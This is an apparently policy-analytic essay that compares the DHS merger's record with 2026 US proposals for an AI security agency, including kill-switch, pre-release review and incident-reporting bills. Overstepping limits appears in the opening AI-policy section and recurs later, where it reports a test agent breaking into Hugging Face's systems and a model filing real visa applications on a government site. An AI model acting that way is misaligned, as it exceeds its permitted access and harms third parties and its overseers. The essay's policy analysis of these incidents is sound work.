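FEMA was the strongest example for critics of the merger. In 2002, Brookings Institution scholars predicted that a merged FEMA might become very good at responding to terrorism but worse at responding to natural disasters, because the larger department would divert its time and attention. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA after the merger, instead promised a faster and more responsive "FEMA on steroids", according to *The Impact of FEMA Reorganization* (Coyne, Leeson and Sobel, 2009).

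Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. The levees in New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and the federal response was slow and disorganized. Perrow thinks much of the federal failure plausibly resulted from FEMA's absorption into DHS, the resulting emphasis on terrorism, and the administration's neglect of natural disasters.

A rival explanation is that leadership mattered more than structure. Many critics also blamed the inexperienced political appointees who held senior jobs at FEMA, and a President can make bad appointments to any agency. FEMA's history supports this view. It was independent in the 1980s, when Reagan's first appointee shifted its focus from natural disasters toward nuclear attack, and in 1992, when critics condemned its response to Hurricane Andrew. It then earned a high reputation under James Witt, its director from 1993, while remaining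 independent.

The Coast Guard's performance after Hurricane Katrina also shows that joining DHS did not by itself ruin an agency. According to Cuéllar, it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. But the law had protected the Coast Guard's independence much more than FEMA's, so its success weakens the case against the merger as a whole without answering criticism of how the merger treated FEMA.

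Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge in February 2005, had announced a reorganization less than seven weeks before Katrina. He abolished the border and transportation directorate, so that its agencies reported directly to him, and he created the policy office and the post of chief intelligence officer that the White House drafters had left out in 2002. He also moved disaster preparedness out of FEMA so that FEMA could concentrate on response and recovery. Critics argued that the people who respond to disasters should also prepare for them. This split took effect only after Katrina, so it cannot explain the failure in New Orleans. Congress largely reversed the split in 2006 but kept FEMA inside DHS.

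The merger may have reduced Congress's influence over disaster relief, a benefit its supporters had not promised. In the 1990s, states with members on the House committees overseeing FEMA tended to get more money per disaster. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study by the same three economists, found no such advantage between the merger and Katrina. Coyne and his co-authors think so many committees now oversaw DHS that no single one could steer the money. Presidents still declared disasters more often in politically important states. The study covers less than three years, and it does not show whether relief arrived faster or went where people needed it most.

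FEMA's recent problems owe more to workload and staffing than to the merger. Currie (2025), a GAO director, testified in *Department of Homeland Security* that disasters costing at least $1 billion rose from 14 in 2018 to 27 in 2024. When Hurricane Milton approached Florida in October 2024, only 9 percent of FEMA's disaster-response workforce was available, because the rest had gone to Hurricane Helene and other emergencies. Even after the merger, more than 30 federal bodies share responsibility for disaster recovery.

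### Problems that should have faded

Some of the department's early troubles were ordinary transition problems. Its headquarters staff worked from the basement of a Navy building, and some offices had no phones for weeks. The agencies brought 650 separate computer systems. Perrow cites a letter in which the head of GAO wrote that private companies need five to seven years to make a merger work, and that government mergers are harder. Even if DHS needed twice as long, problems caused only by the transition should have faded by 2017.

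GAO's list of high-risk federal programs provides a long record for assessing the merger. GAO added the creation of DHS to the list in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved into the department, so the listing began as a warning rather than a judgment on results. GAO cited the size of the task, the agencies' existing problems, and the serious consequences for the country if the department failed.

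The listing has since narrowed to information technology and financial management. Currie reports that auditors gave the department's financial statements a clean opinion every year from fiscal 2013 to 2024, but in those years never gave one on the controls meant to keep the statements reliable. DHS aims to get a clean opinion on its controls by November 2029, more than 26 years after it opened. FEMA still used six separate systems for finance and purchasing in 2025.

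The department has made even less progress with its personnel systems. Between 2005 and 2023 it spent at least $262 million on replacing paper processes and merging duplicate systems, according to ExecutiveGov (2025), a trade publication reporting on a GAO audit. It drew up goals for the project in 2011, 2020 and 2022, and the 2022 goals were still a draft in April 2025. These failures have lasted too long to be blamed on the transition to a merged department. A likely cause is that DHS combined large agencies that already had their own systems and gave them little reason to abandon the ones that worked for them.

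In its letter of July 2026, GAO counted 507 open recommendations to DHS, up from 459 in March 2025. That total is a poor measure of performance, because a department with so many missions attracts many audits. DHS had carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole. It therefore looks better than average at acting on GAO's advice, even if it has not fixed its oldest problems.

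DHS has also been short of permanent leaders. GAO sent copies of the letter to 17 DHS officials, six of whom were serving in an acting capacity. They included the heads of FEMA, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the officials in charge of management and finance. A President can fill such vacancies without changing the department's structure, so they are weak evidence about the merger, but they do make decade-long projects harder to finish.

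### Staff who stayed away

Recruiting for the new department was difficult from the start. The government planned to transfer 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office, but Perrow reports that only 22 joined and most of the others chose to stay at the FBI, which had higher status and more reliable funding. More than 15 people declined invitations to apply for the top job in the department's intelligence unit. These refusals left DHS short of experts in areas where it had to start almost from nothing.

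Low morale lasted much longer. In surveys of federal employees, DHS came last of 36 agencies for job satisfaction in 2006, and it ranked last among large agencies for most of the 2010s. It's hard to know how much of this to blame on the merger. The department employs tens of thousands of airport screeners and border officers, whose jobs would be stressful in any department, and within DHS the Coast Guard usually scored well above the TSA. For many years the screeners also had lower pay and weaker job protections than most federal staff, because of ATSA rather than the Homeland Security Act. Missed paychecks during shutdowns in 2026 gave employees a new reason to leave, also unrelated to the merger.

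### More than 100 committees

Congress merged the agencies but not the committees that oversaw them. The 9/11 Commission asked in 2004 for a single main point of oversight for homeland security. Ten years later, Secretary Jeh Johnson told the House that 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw his department (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, *Turf Wars*, 2015). Rivalry between committees had begun before the department opened, when four Senate committees claimed the right to review the nominations of its first leaders. The House later made its homeland security committee permanent but let other committees keep much of their authority.

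Ridge said that he and his top assistants testified 160 times in the first year, and that the department gave Congress more than 1,300 briefings, each of which took 24 to 48 hours to prepare. If he meant hours of work, preparing the briefings was a year's work for 15 to 30 full-time employees, a tiny part of a workforce of 180,000. The testimony was a heavier burden because it fell on the few people who could settle disputes between the merged agencies, when they had the most to settle.

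O'Hara and colleagues argue that competing committees also delay routine laws and send the department conflicting demands. Most of the group worked for the House Homeland Security Committee when they wrote, and the rest had worked there earlier. That committee would gain power from the change they propose. But the 9/11 Commission, which had no such interest, asked for the same change, and its chair and vice chair repeated the request in 2013.

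Perrow gives the best reason for keeping several committees. A committee that follows the Coast Guard closely can protest when the Coast Guard's rescue work loses funding, while a single powerful committee could ignore the complaint. This matters because missions that predate the department have few other defenders. But Congress could keep some of that protection with far fewer than 108 overseers, for example by having one committee in each chamber lead and a few others review particular missions.

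Unlike the early shortage of phones, this problem is unlikely to fade with time. It is a fault in the design of the merger, and the secretary cannot fix it by reorganizing the department. The House and the Senate could each fix it by changing their own rules, without the President's signature, but committee leaders would have to give up power over agencies that matter to their voters and donors.

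## Competing designs for a federal AI agency in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model under test that was supposed to fill out a practice form but found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

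Because no mass-casualty attack had occurred, Congress and the White House were responding to warnings, without the pressure of autumn 2001. Their proposals differ mainly in how much power they would give the government and whether an existing body would hold that power.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Strongest power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | The director of national intelligence | Coordination and advice | At work, with a report due in February |
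| Barrett's White House office | A new Cabinet member | Coordination and advice | Introduced in October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | Ordering a shutdown | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency | Holding back a model's release | In two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Suspending development in an emergency | In House committees, with a rewrite under way |
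| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department | Pausing advanced development | Introduced in both chambers, due back in January |
| Human Control Over AI Act | An independent regulator | Banning some models until safeguards exist | Planned |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside a DHS agency | Investigating incidents | Introduced in the House |

Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next one.

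### Coordinators in the White House

President Trump began with a coordinator, as Bush had in 2001. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", which he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The task force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

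The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its recommendations are due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety limits). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to follow up on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that AI executives signed in late September. The President's science advisers will study the risks. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* also lists committees on critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

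Clayton argues for the Force by saying the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He wants candid talks that keep officials informed about each step in AI development without holding companies back. The Force's clearest advantage is speed, since it needed no legislation or new workforce. Within days of its creation, it was telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat.

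It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored such an instruction. The Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches, so the administration had not yet decided whether to back its warning with a legal requirement. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published advice, also voluntary, on preparing for and responding to AI incidents.

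Clayton has one advantage over Ridge, who had only a White House office, because the Force's leaders run agencies with their own legal powers. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A company therefore has some reason to cooperate even without a new rule. But these powers were not designed for AI accidents, and Clayton cannot order another agency to use them.

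Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether it would be more than a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article reports that the Force must also study the consequences of excessive regulation. That is a reasonable subject, although Trump had made his view known before the review began.

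Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, would establish the coordinator's post in law. His bill of 9 October would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Threats in the White House, MeriTalk reported. Its head would sit in the Cabinet, need Senate confirmation and advise the President on AI. Five deputies, also confirmed by the Senate, would handle national security, the economy and workforce, and relations with other governments and companies. Barrett says the country needs "a seat at the table" for someone who watches the technology and makes sure strong guardrails are in place.

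The bill would require the head of the office to appear before Congress regularly, which would avoid the dispute over testimony that weakened Ridge. The office would also survive a change of President. But Barrett modeled it on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates agencies that mostly belong to other departments. His new Cabinet member would likewise depend on other agencies to act. The need for six Senate confirmations could also delay an office meant to respond to a fast-moving technology.

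### A shutdown power for DHS

The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Lieu called the bill an urgent, common-sense response to a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out how the power would work:

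1. Within 90 days of the bill's passage, DHS would issue rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems.
2. A company would report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days.
3. DHS would consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and could then order a slowdown or shutdown.
4. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

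The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, at US cloud computing prices. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company at that threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, and the larger penalty would be more than 14 times that amount. The penalty would matter much less to a company earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

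The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately provoke bad behavior, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. If the revenue test applies to each new model separately, the bill would also exempt a model in its first year on the market, when people know least about how it behaves.

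The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Companies need to provoke dangerous behavior in tests to find it, and reporting every such result would overwhelm DHS. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by ending the exclusion once a model reaches systems outside the test.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In early December the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu will have more influence in January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

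### What CISA could take on

DHS would probably draw most of its technical expertise for this work from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal computer networks and infrastructure such as power grids. CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and lost roughly 1,000 of them within a year.

Members of both parties want to rebuild some of that capacity. Gottheimer has urged Congress to check that CISA has enough staff, technology and money. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November, along with staffing protections, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

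House Republicans have introduced four bills to help CISA and DHS deal with AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would start a pilot program to bring in specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Another would have CISA help federal agencies see which AI agents are running on their networks, limit what those agents can access, and switch them off if necessary. A third would write into law DHS's existing responsibility for the security of the information technology industry.

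These three steps are modest, but they suit an agency that has just lost so many people. None would have CISA judge whether a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, was safe to release. The Kill Switch Act would require an even harder judgment from DHS, which would have to decide within days or hours of an incident whether to shut down a system that many businesses might depend on.

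### Reviews before release

Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would bring the government in earlier. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The Commerce Department would write the rules. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, would examine each covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

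The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace this review, and that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to do it. The point about clearances is strong, because testers may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work.

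Trump had already chosen the voluntary version. On 2 June he ordered agencies to develop a framework under which companies could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

If the government missed its deadline under Gottheimer's bill, the company could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but a shortage of reviewers would weaken the safeguard just when many new models were arriving. An administration that disliked the law could also undermine it by leaving posts empty.

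### An under secretary at the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would create a new office inside an existing department, Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Trahan and other members of both parties. Developers of the most advanced models would have to adopt a safety plan, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the auditors.

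The secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, this power would cover development and internal use as well as release. The bill could therefore apply to a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists loss of control among the incidents that companies must report. The only exception it mentions for tests applies to incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

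In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican sponsoring the bill, cited the Hugging Face escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her argument for disclosure does not depend on the government predicting which model will cause harm, because a report of an incident at one company can warn the others.

The bill contains little about the office that would do all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the under secretary's position is a single line in the definitions. The official would have 180 days from the bill's passage to issue the required rules while also hiring the people to write them. Trahan's summary lists three sets of rules with that deadline, and all three would need notice and comment. The secretary of commerce would appoint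 the under secretary, so the appointment at least would not have to wait for a Senate vote.

Obernolte's second bill builds on an existing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models but has no law of its own to protect it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the bill in June, which would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "standards" in the current name with "security". An established CAISI could supply some of the expertise the new under secretary would need.

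The FRONTIER Act's most disputed clause would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Companies would then face one set of rules instead of 50, but a weak federal law would also block stronger state laws. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed, and that Politico reported she might go ahead without him. Trahan's new version would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones with little human involvement.

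### A department before development resumes

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to pause advanced AI development while the government builds a regulator. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies could not resume covered work until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

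Sanders calls AI "a national emergency" that is outpacing people's ability to control it. He accepts that it can help medicine and science but thinks a handful of companies have too much power over it, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His best argument for the pause is that, under the other designs, companies could train several generations of models while an agency was still hiring. The pause would also make companies want the department to open quickly, because they could not continue until it did.

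The same rule would give the department's opponents an easy way to stop AI development. A President who refused to nominate its leaders, or a Congress that withheld its money, could extend the pause without another vote on whether AI was too dangerous. The bill also would not pause work in other countries. If a foreign developer caught up, American rules would protect the public from fewer of the most dangerous systems.

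The definition of superintelligence is another problem. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut the model down. If meeting any one of these is enough, some existing models may already qualify, since OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. If a model must meet them all, companies could argue for years about whether it does. This uncertainty matters because the government could break up a company that violated the ban, and its executives could go to prison for decades.

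### An independent regulator

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who also sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a narrower ban under an independent regulator with auditors inside the laboratories. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who released unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal charges.

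On-site auditors could see models that a company uses only internally, and would not have to wait for the company to report an accident. This is the strongest part of the plan, because the public learns about work inside a laboratory mostly from the company itself. The auditors would need the expertise to understand that work and the independence to report it. A regulator might struggle to hire such people because AI companies want them too.

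Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has also called for an independent safety agency, along with mandatory breach reporting and bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Independence matters more for AI than it did for airport screening, because the government is also promoting the AI industry and relying on it to compete with China. An official who answers directly to the President could find it hard to halt a model the President regards as a national advantage.

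### Investigators who cannot regulate

Other members of Congress want to investigate failures first. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to investigate the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also proposed an investigation board without regulatory power.

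Luttrell and Torres would bar anyone from using the board's findings to impose civil or criminal liability. Engineers could then speak more freely about mistakes, as they can when the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

This design fits the uncertainty about AI most easily, since nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But a company could ignore the board's recommendations, and the board could act only after an accident. If the main worry is a single catastrophe, the board would make more sense alongside a regulator than in place of one.

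In November, House members launched a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that is supposed to assess the causes of incidents quickly and inform Congress. Its members can call contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, but a caucus has no technical staff comparable to an investigation board's.

### The case against a new agency

Trump's main argument against regulation is the race with China. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser", he told technology executives in September (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). A mandatory review could delay every American model by up to two months while Chinese developers continued working. This objection is strongest against the Sanders-Casar pause, which has no fixed end, and weakest against incident reporting, which need not delay a release.

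Supporters of voluntary commitments can also point out that AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and cites the way the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison only partly supports him, because banks that talk constantly with the Federal Reserve also know that it can penalize them.

The visa applications are some evidence that voluntary reporting works. Anthropic told the government about them itself, the State Department did not process any of them, and the department said its systems had not been compromised. But the model filed them between May and August, and the public did not hear about them until October. Under a voluntary system, the government also learns only about incidents that companies notice and decide to disclose, so one report cannot show how many others go unreported.

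Some opponents think existing law is enough. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Democrats should panic when they could use the laws they already have. They also suggest that heavy spending at Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than safety, could be the reason for talk of a slowdown. If they are right, Congress should be wary of designing an agency around the companies' warnings. But the breach at Hugging Face happened regardless of the companies' finances, so the risk exists even if their warnings are insincere.

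Congress could also rely on the courts. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a Senate bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Trahan has a similar one in the House. This would give companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve each model. Liability works best for damage that a company can afford to pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit adds little once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns.

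Another objection is that AI is used in too many industries for one regulator to understand. The Force's review covers banks, farms, energy and transportation, which federal agencies already oversee. Those agencies are better placed to judge whether a bank or a power company is using AI safely. But none of them would naturally test whether a new model can write a cyberattack that works against all of their industries. A small central body could do that without taking over the rest of their work.

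### A new Congress and the same President

The November elections changed the prospects for most of these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. The Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

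Democrats will still need Republican votes, since they are four short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. After the elections, Trump shared a picture of a red cap with the word "VETO" on it, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if none of their own members defected.

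Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump's appointees would be in charge of enforcing the law until January 2029. A secretary who thought AI needed little regulation could decline to use the shutdown powers in the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts. It would be harder for the administration to quietly neglect to enforce duties that fall directly on companies, such as reporting incidents.

A compromise has some support. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote jointly to Clayton to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White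 House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Sanders thinks Trump may be open to persuasion because "he changes his mind every day".

Democrats also disagree about which committees should write the laws. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports a joint one with the House. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their jurisdictions. Cruz said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on 1 December, has promised an ambitious agenda for January but has not said whether he wants a new committee.

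## What the record implies for building an AI security agency after an attack

So far, Congress has debated AI security in response to warnings and to incidents that fell far short of the attacks of 2001. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and in early December, about 135 days later, none of the AI security bills had become law. ATSA became law 69 days after the 2001 attacks. Members had at least started quickly on AI, since the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong. A handful of sponsors can introduce a bill, but passing one takes majorities in both chambers, and in 2001 it took an attack to produce those majorities.

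### Three positions on timing

The think tank IFP argues for building the agency before any attack, based on the government's response when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. The White House hastily set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and CISA still had no access to the model weeks later. By IFP's account, the government had had more than a year of warning that models were close to this level.

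Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Friedman's *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* draws on his reporting of the September 2001 attacks and calls for a radical rethink before a crisis forces leaders to improvise. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise now. A 2025 article in Just Security warns that one large AI disaster could stall innovation, which gives people who care mostly about progress a reason to prepare too. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, see little prospect of settling the debate over safety and innovation, but still want the Force to prepare for the worst case.

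The weakness of this position is political. The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency seven months before the attacks, and the government largely ignored the proposal. Auditors had also described the failures at airport checkpoints in detail but got little attention.

Few people openly recommend waiting for an attack, so the case for legislating quickly afterwards is mostly inferred from the TSA. An attack produces large majorities that may not last, and hard deadlines keep an agency working after public attention fades. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects lawmaking on AI to come in short bursts after frightening events, though he was describing how Congress behaves rather than recommending it.

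The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), by a university student who interviewed AI safety researchers, argues that the government should have legal authority in advance to shut down a dangerous system. It also calls for finished bills that Congress could pass as soon as a crisis makes that possible. In 2002, five White House aides wrote the plan for DHS in secret within weeks, and congressional staff found gaps as soon as they saw it. A bill that experts had already criticized in public would probably have fewer gaps.

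The third position is to enlarge existing bodies and reorganize later, if at all. Representative Obernolte, who wants to put CAISI into law, thinks it unhealthy for each new administration to start its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls on Congress to give CAISI more money, protection from political turnover and more influence over other agencies. Experience with DHS supports their caution. Moore (2011), in *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a ‘cautionary tale’*, reported on a study of management lessons from the post-attack reorganizations.

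Britain has taken this third course since the incidents of 2026. In October it announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The first and third positions are compatible. IFP, for example, wants Congress to enlarge CAISI before the next surprise. Supporters of a new agency would answer that an enlarged office is still subject to its parent department's priorities.

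Politicians can use the expectation of an emergency for other ends, much as they can use an emergency itself, so building an agency early doesn't keep politics out of its design. Cuéllar's *“Securing” the Nation* (2009) describes how President Franklin Roosevelt merged half a dozen health, education and social insurance bureaus into a Federal Security Agency in 1939, more than two years before Pearl Harbor. He used the merger to gain more control over the bureaus, and he used the language of security to win support for domestic programs. By 1943 the agency also had an office that worked on biological weapons.

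The table shows what each position would probably mean for five choices that Congress faced in 2001 and 2002. Most entries are inferences, because the published proposals rarely cover all five.

| Choice | Build before an attack | Legislate quickly afterwards | Enlarge existing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Specialists hired over several years | New staff, with borrowed and contract experts at first | CAISI's present staff and new recruits |
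| Deadlines | Set to match the pace of hiring | Short, and written into the law | Tied to yearly budgets |
| Notice and comment | Kept | Waived for urgent rules | Kept, apart from existing emergency powers |
| Coordinator or consolidation | Either | A new agency, perhaps followed by a merger | A coordinator, at least at first |
| Finding the cause | Study of smaller incidents | Inquiry after the law | Inquiry before any reorganization |

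### Who would do the work

The TSA could train a screener in weeks. Model evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, need much more knowledge before they start.

In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung describe three methods the UK institute uses. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model. Specialists in a particular threat try to get dangerous help from it. In controlled trials, staff measure whether novices do better at potentially harmful tasks with AI help. Evaluators also have to read long records of a model's reasoning, because a low score can come from a badly written test question as well as from a weak model.

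The UK built its institute almost from nothing. In June 2023 the department that houses it had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the institute, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Eleven weeks later, the new team's members had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. After almost eight months, the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had published its first test results, for models already on the market (AISI, *Fourth progress report*, 2024).

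AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), more than 30 by the end of 2025. It now has more than 100 technical staff.

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It recently got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its base budget has been $10 million for three straight years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

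| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Started | June 2023 | 2023 |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers in February 2024, over 30 in May 2024, over 100 technical staff in 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff in 2026 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, or about $88 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan |
| Early model tests | Tests before release under way by February 2024, first published results in May 2024 | Joint test with the UK institute in November 2024 |
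| Leadership | An interim director since September 2025 | Two directors gone in 2026, now an acting one |

The date of the joint test comes from AISI's list of its publications.

Both governments have struggled to hire. According to Computer Weekly, the British taskforce said that its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join, and that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also cites rigid promotion rules and slow security clearances, which can keep experts who have not lived long in Britain out of classified discussions. In the United States, IFP's cost estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but IFP says senior researchers would need more.

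ATSA let the TSA set screeners' pay outside civil service rules, and the same freedom would help an AI security agency recruit if it used it to pay more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggests another remedy, recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty".

CAISI has had more trouble keeping senior people than the UK institute has. The UK institute lost two early research leaders within months, one of whom returned to his university. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports other departures.

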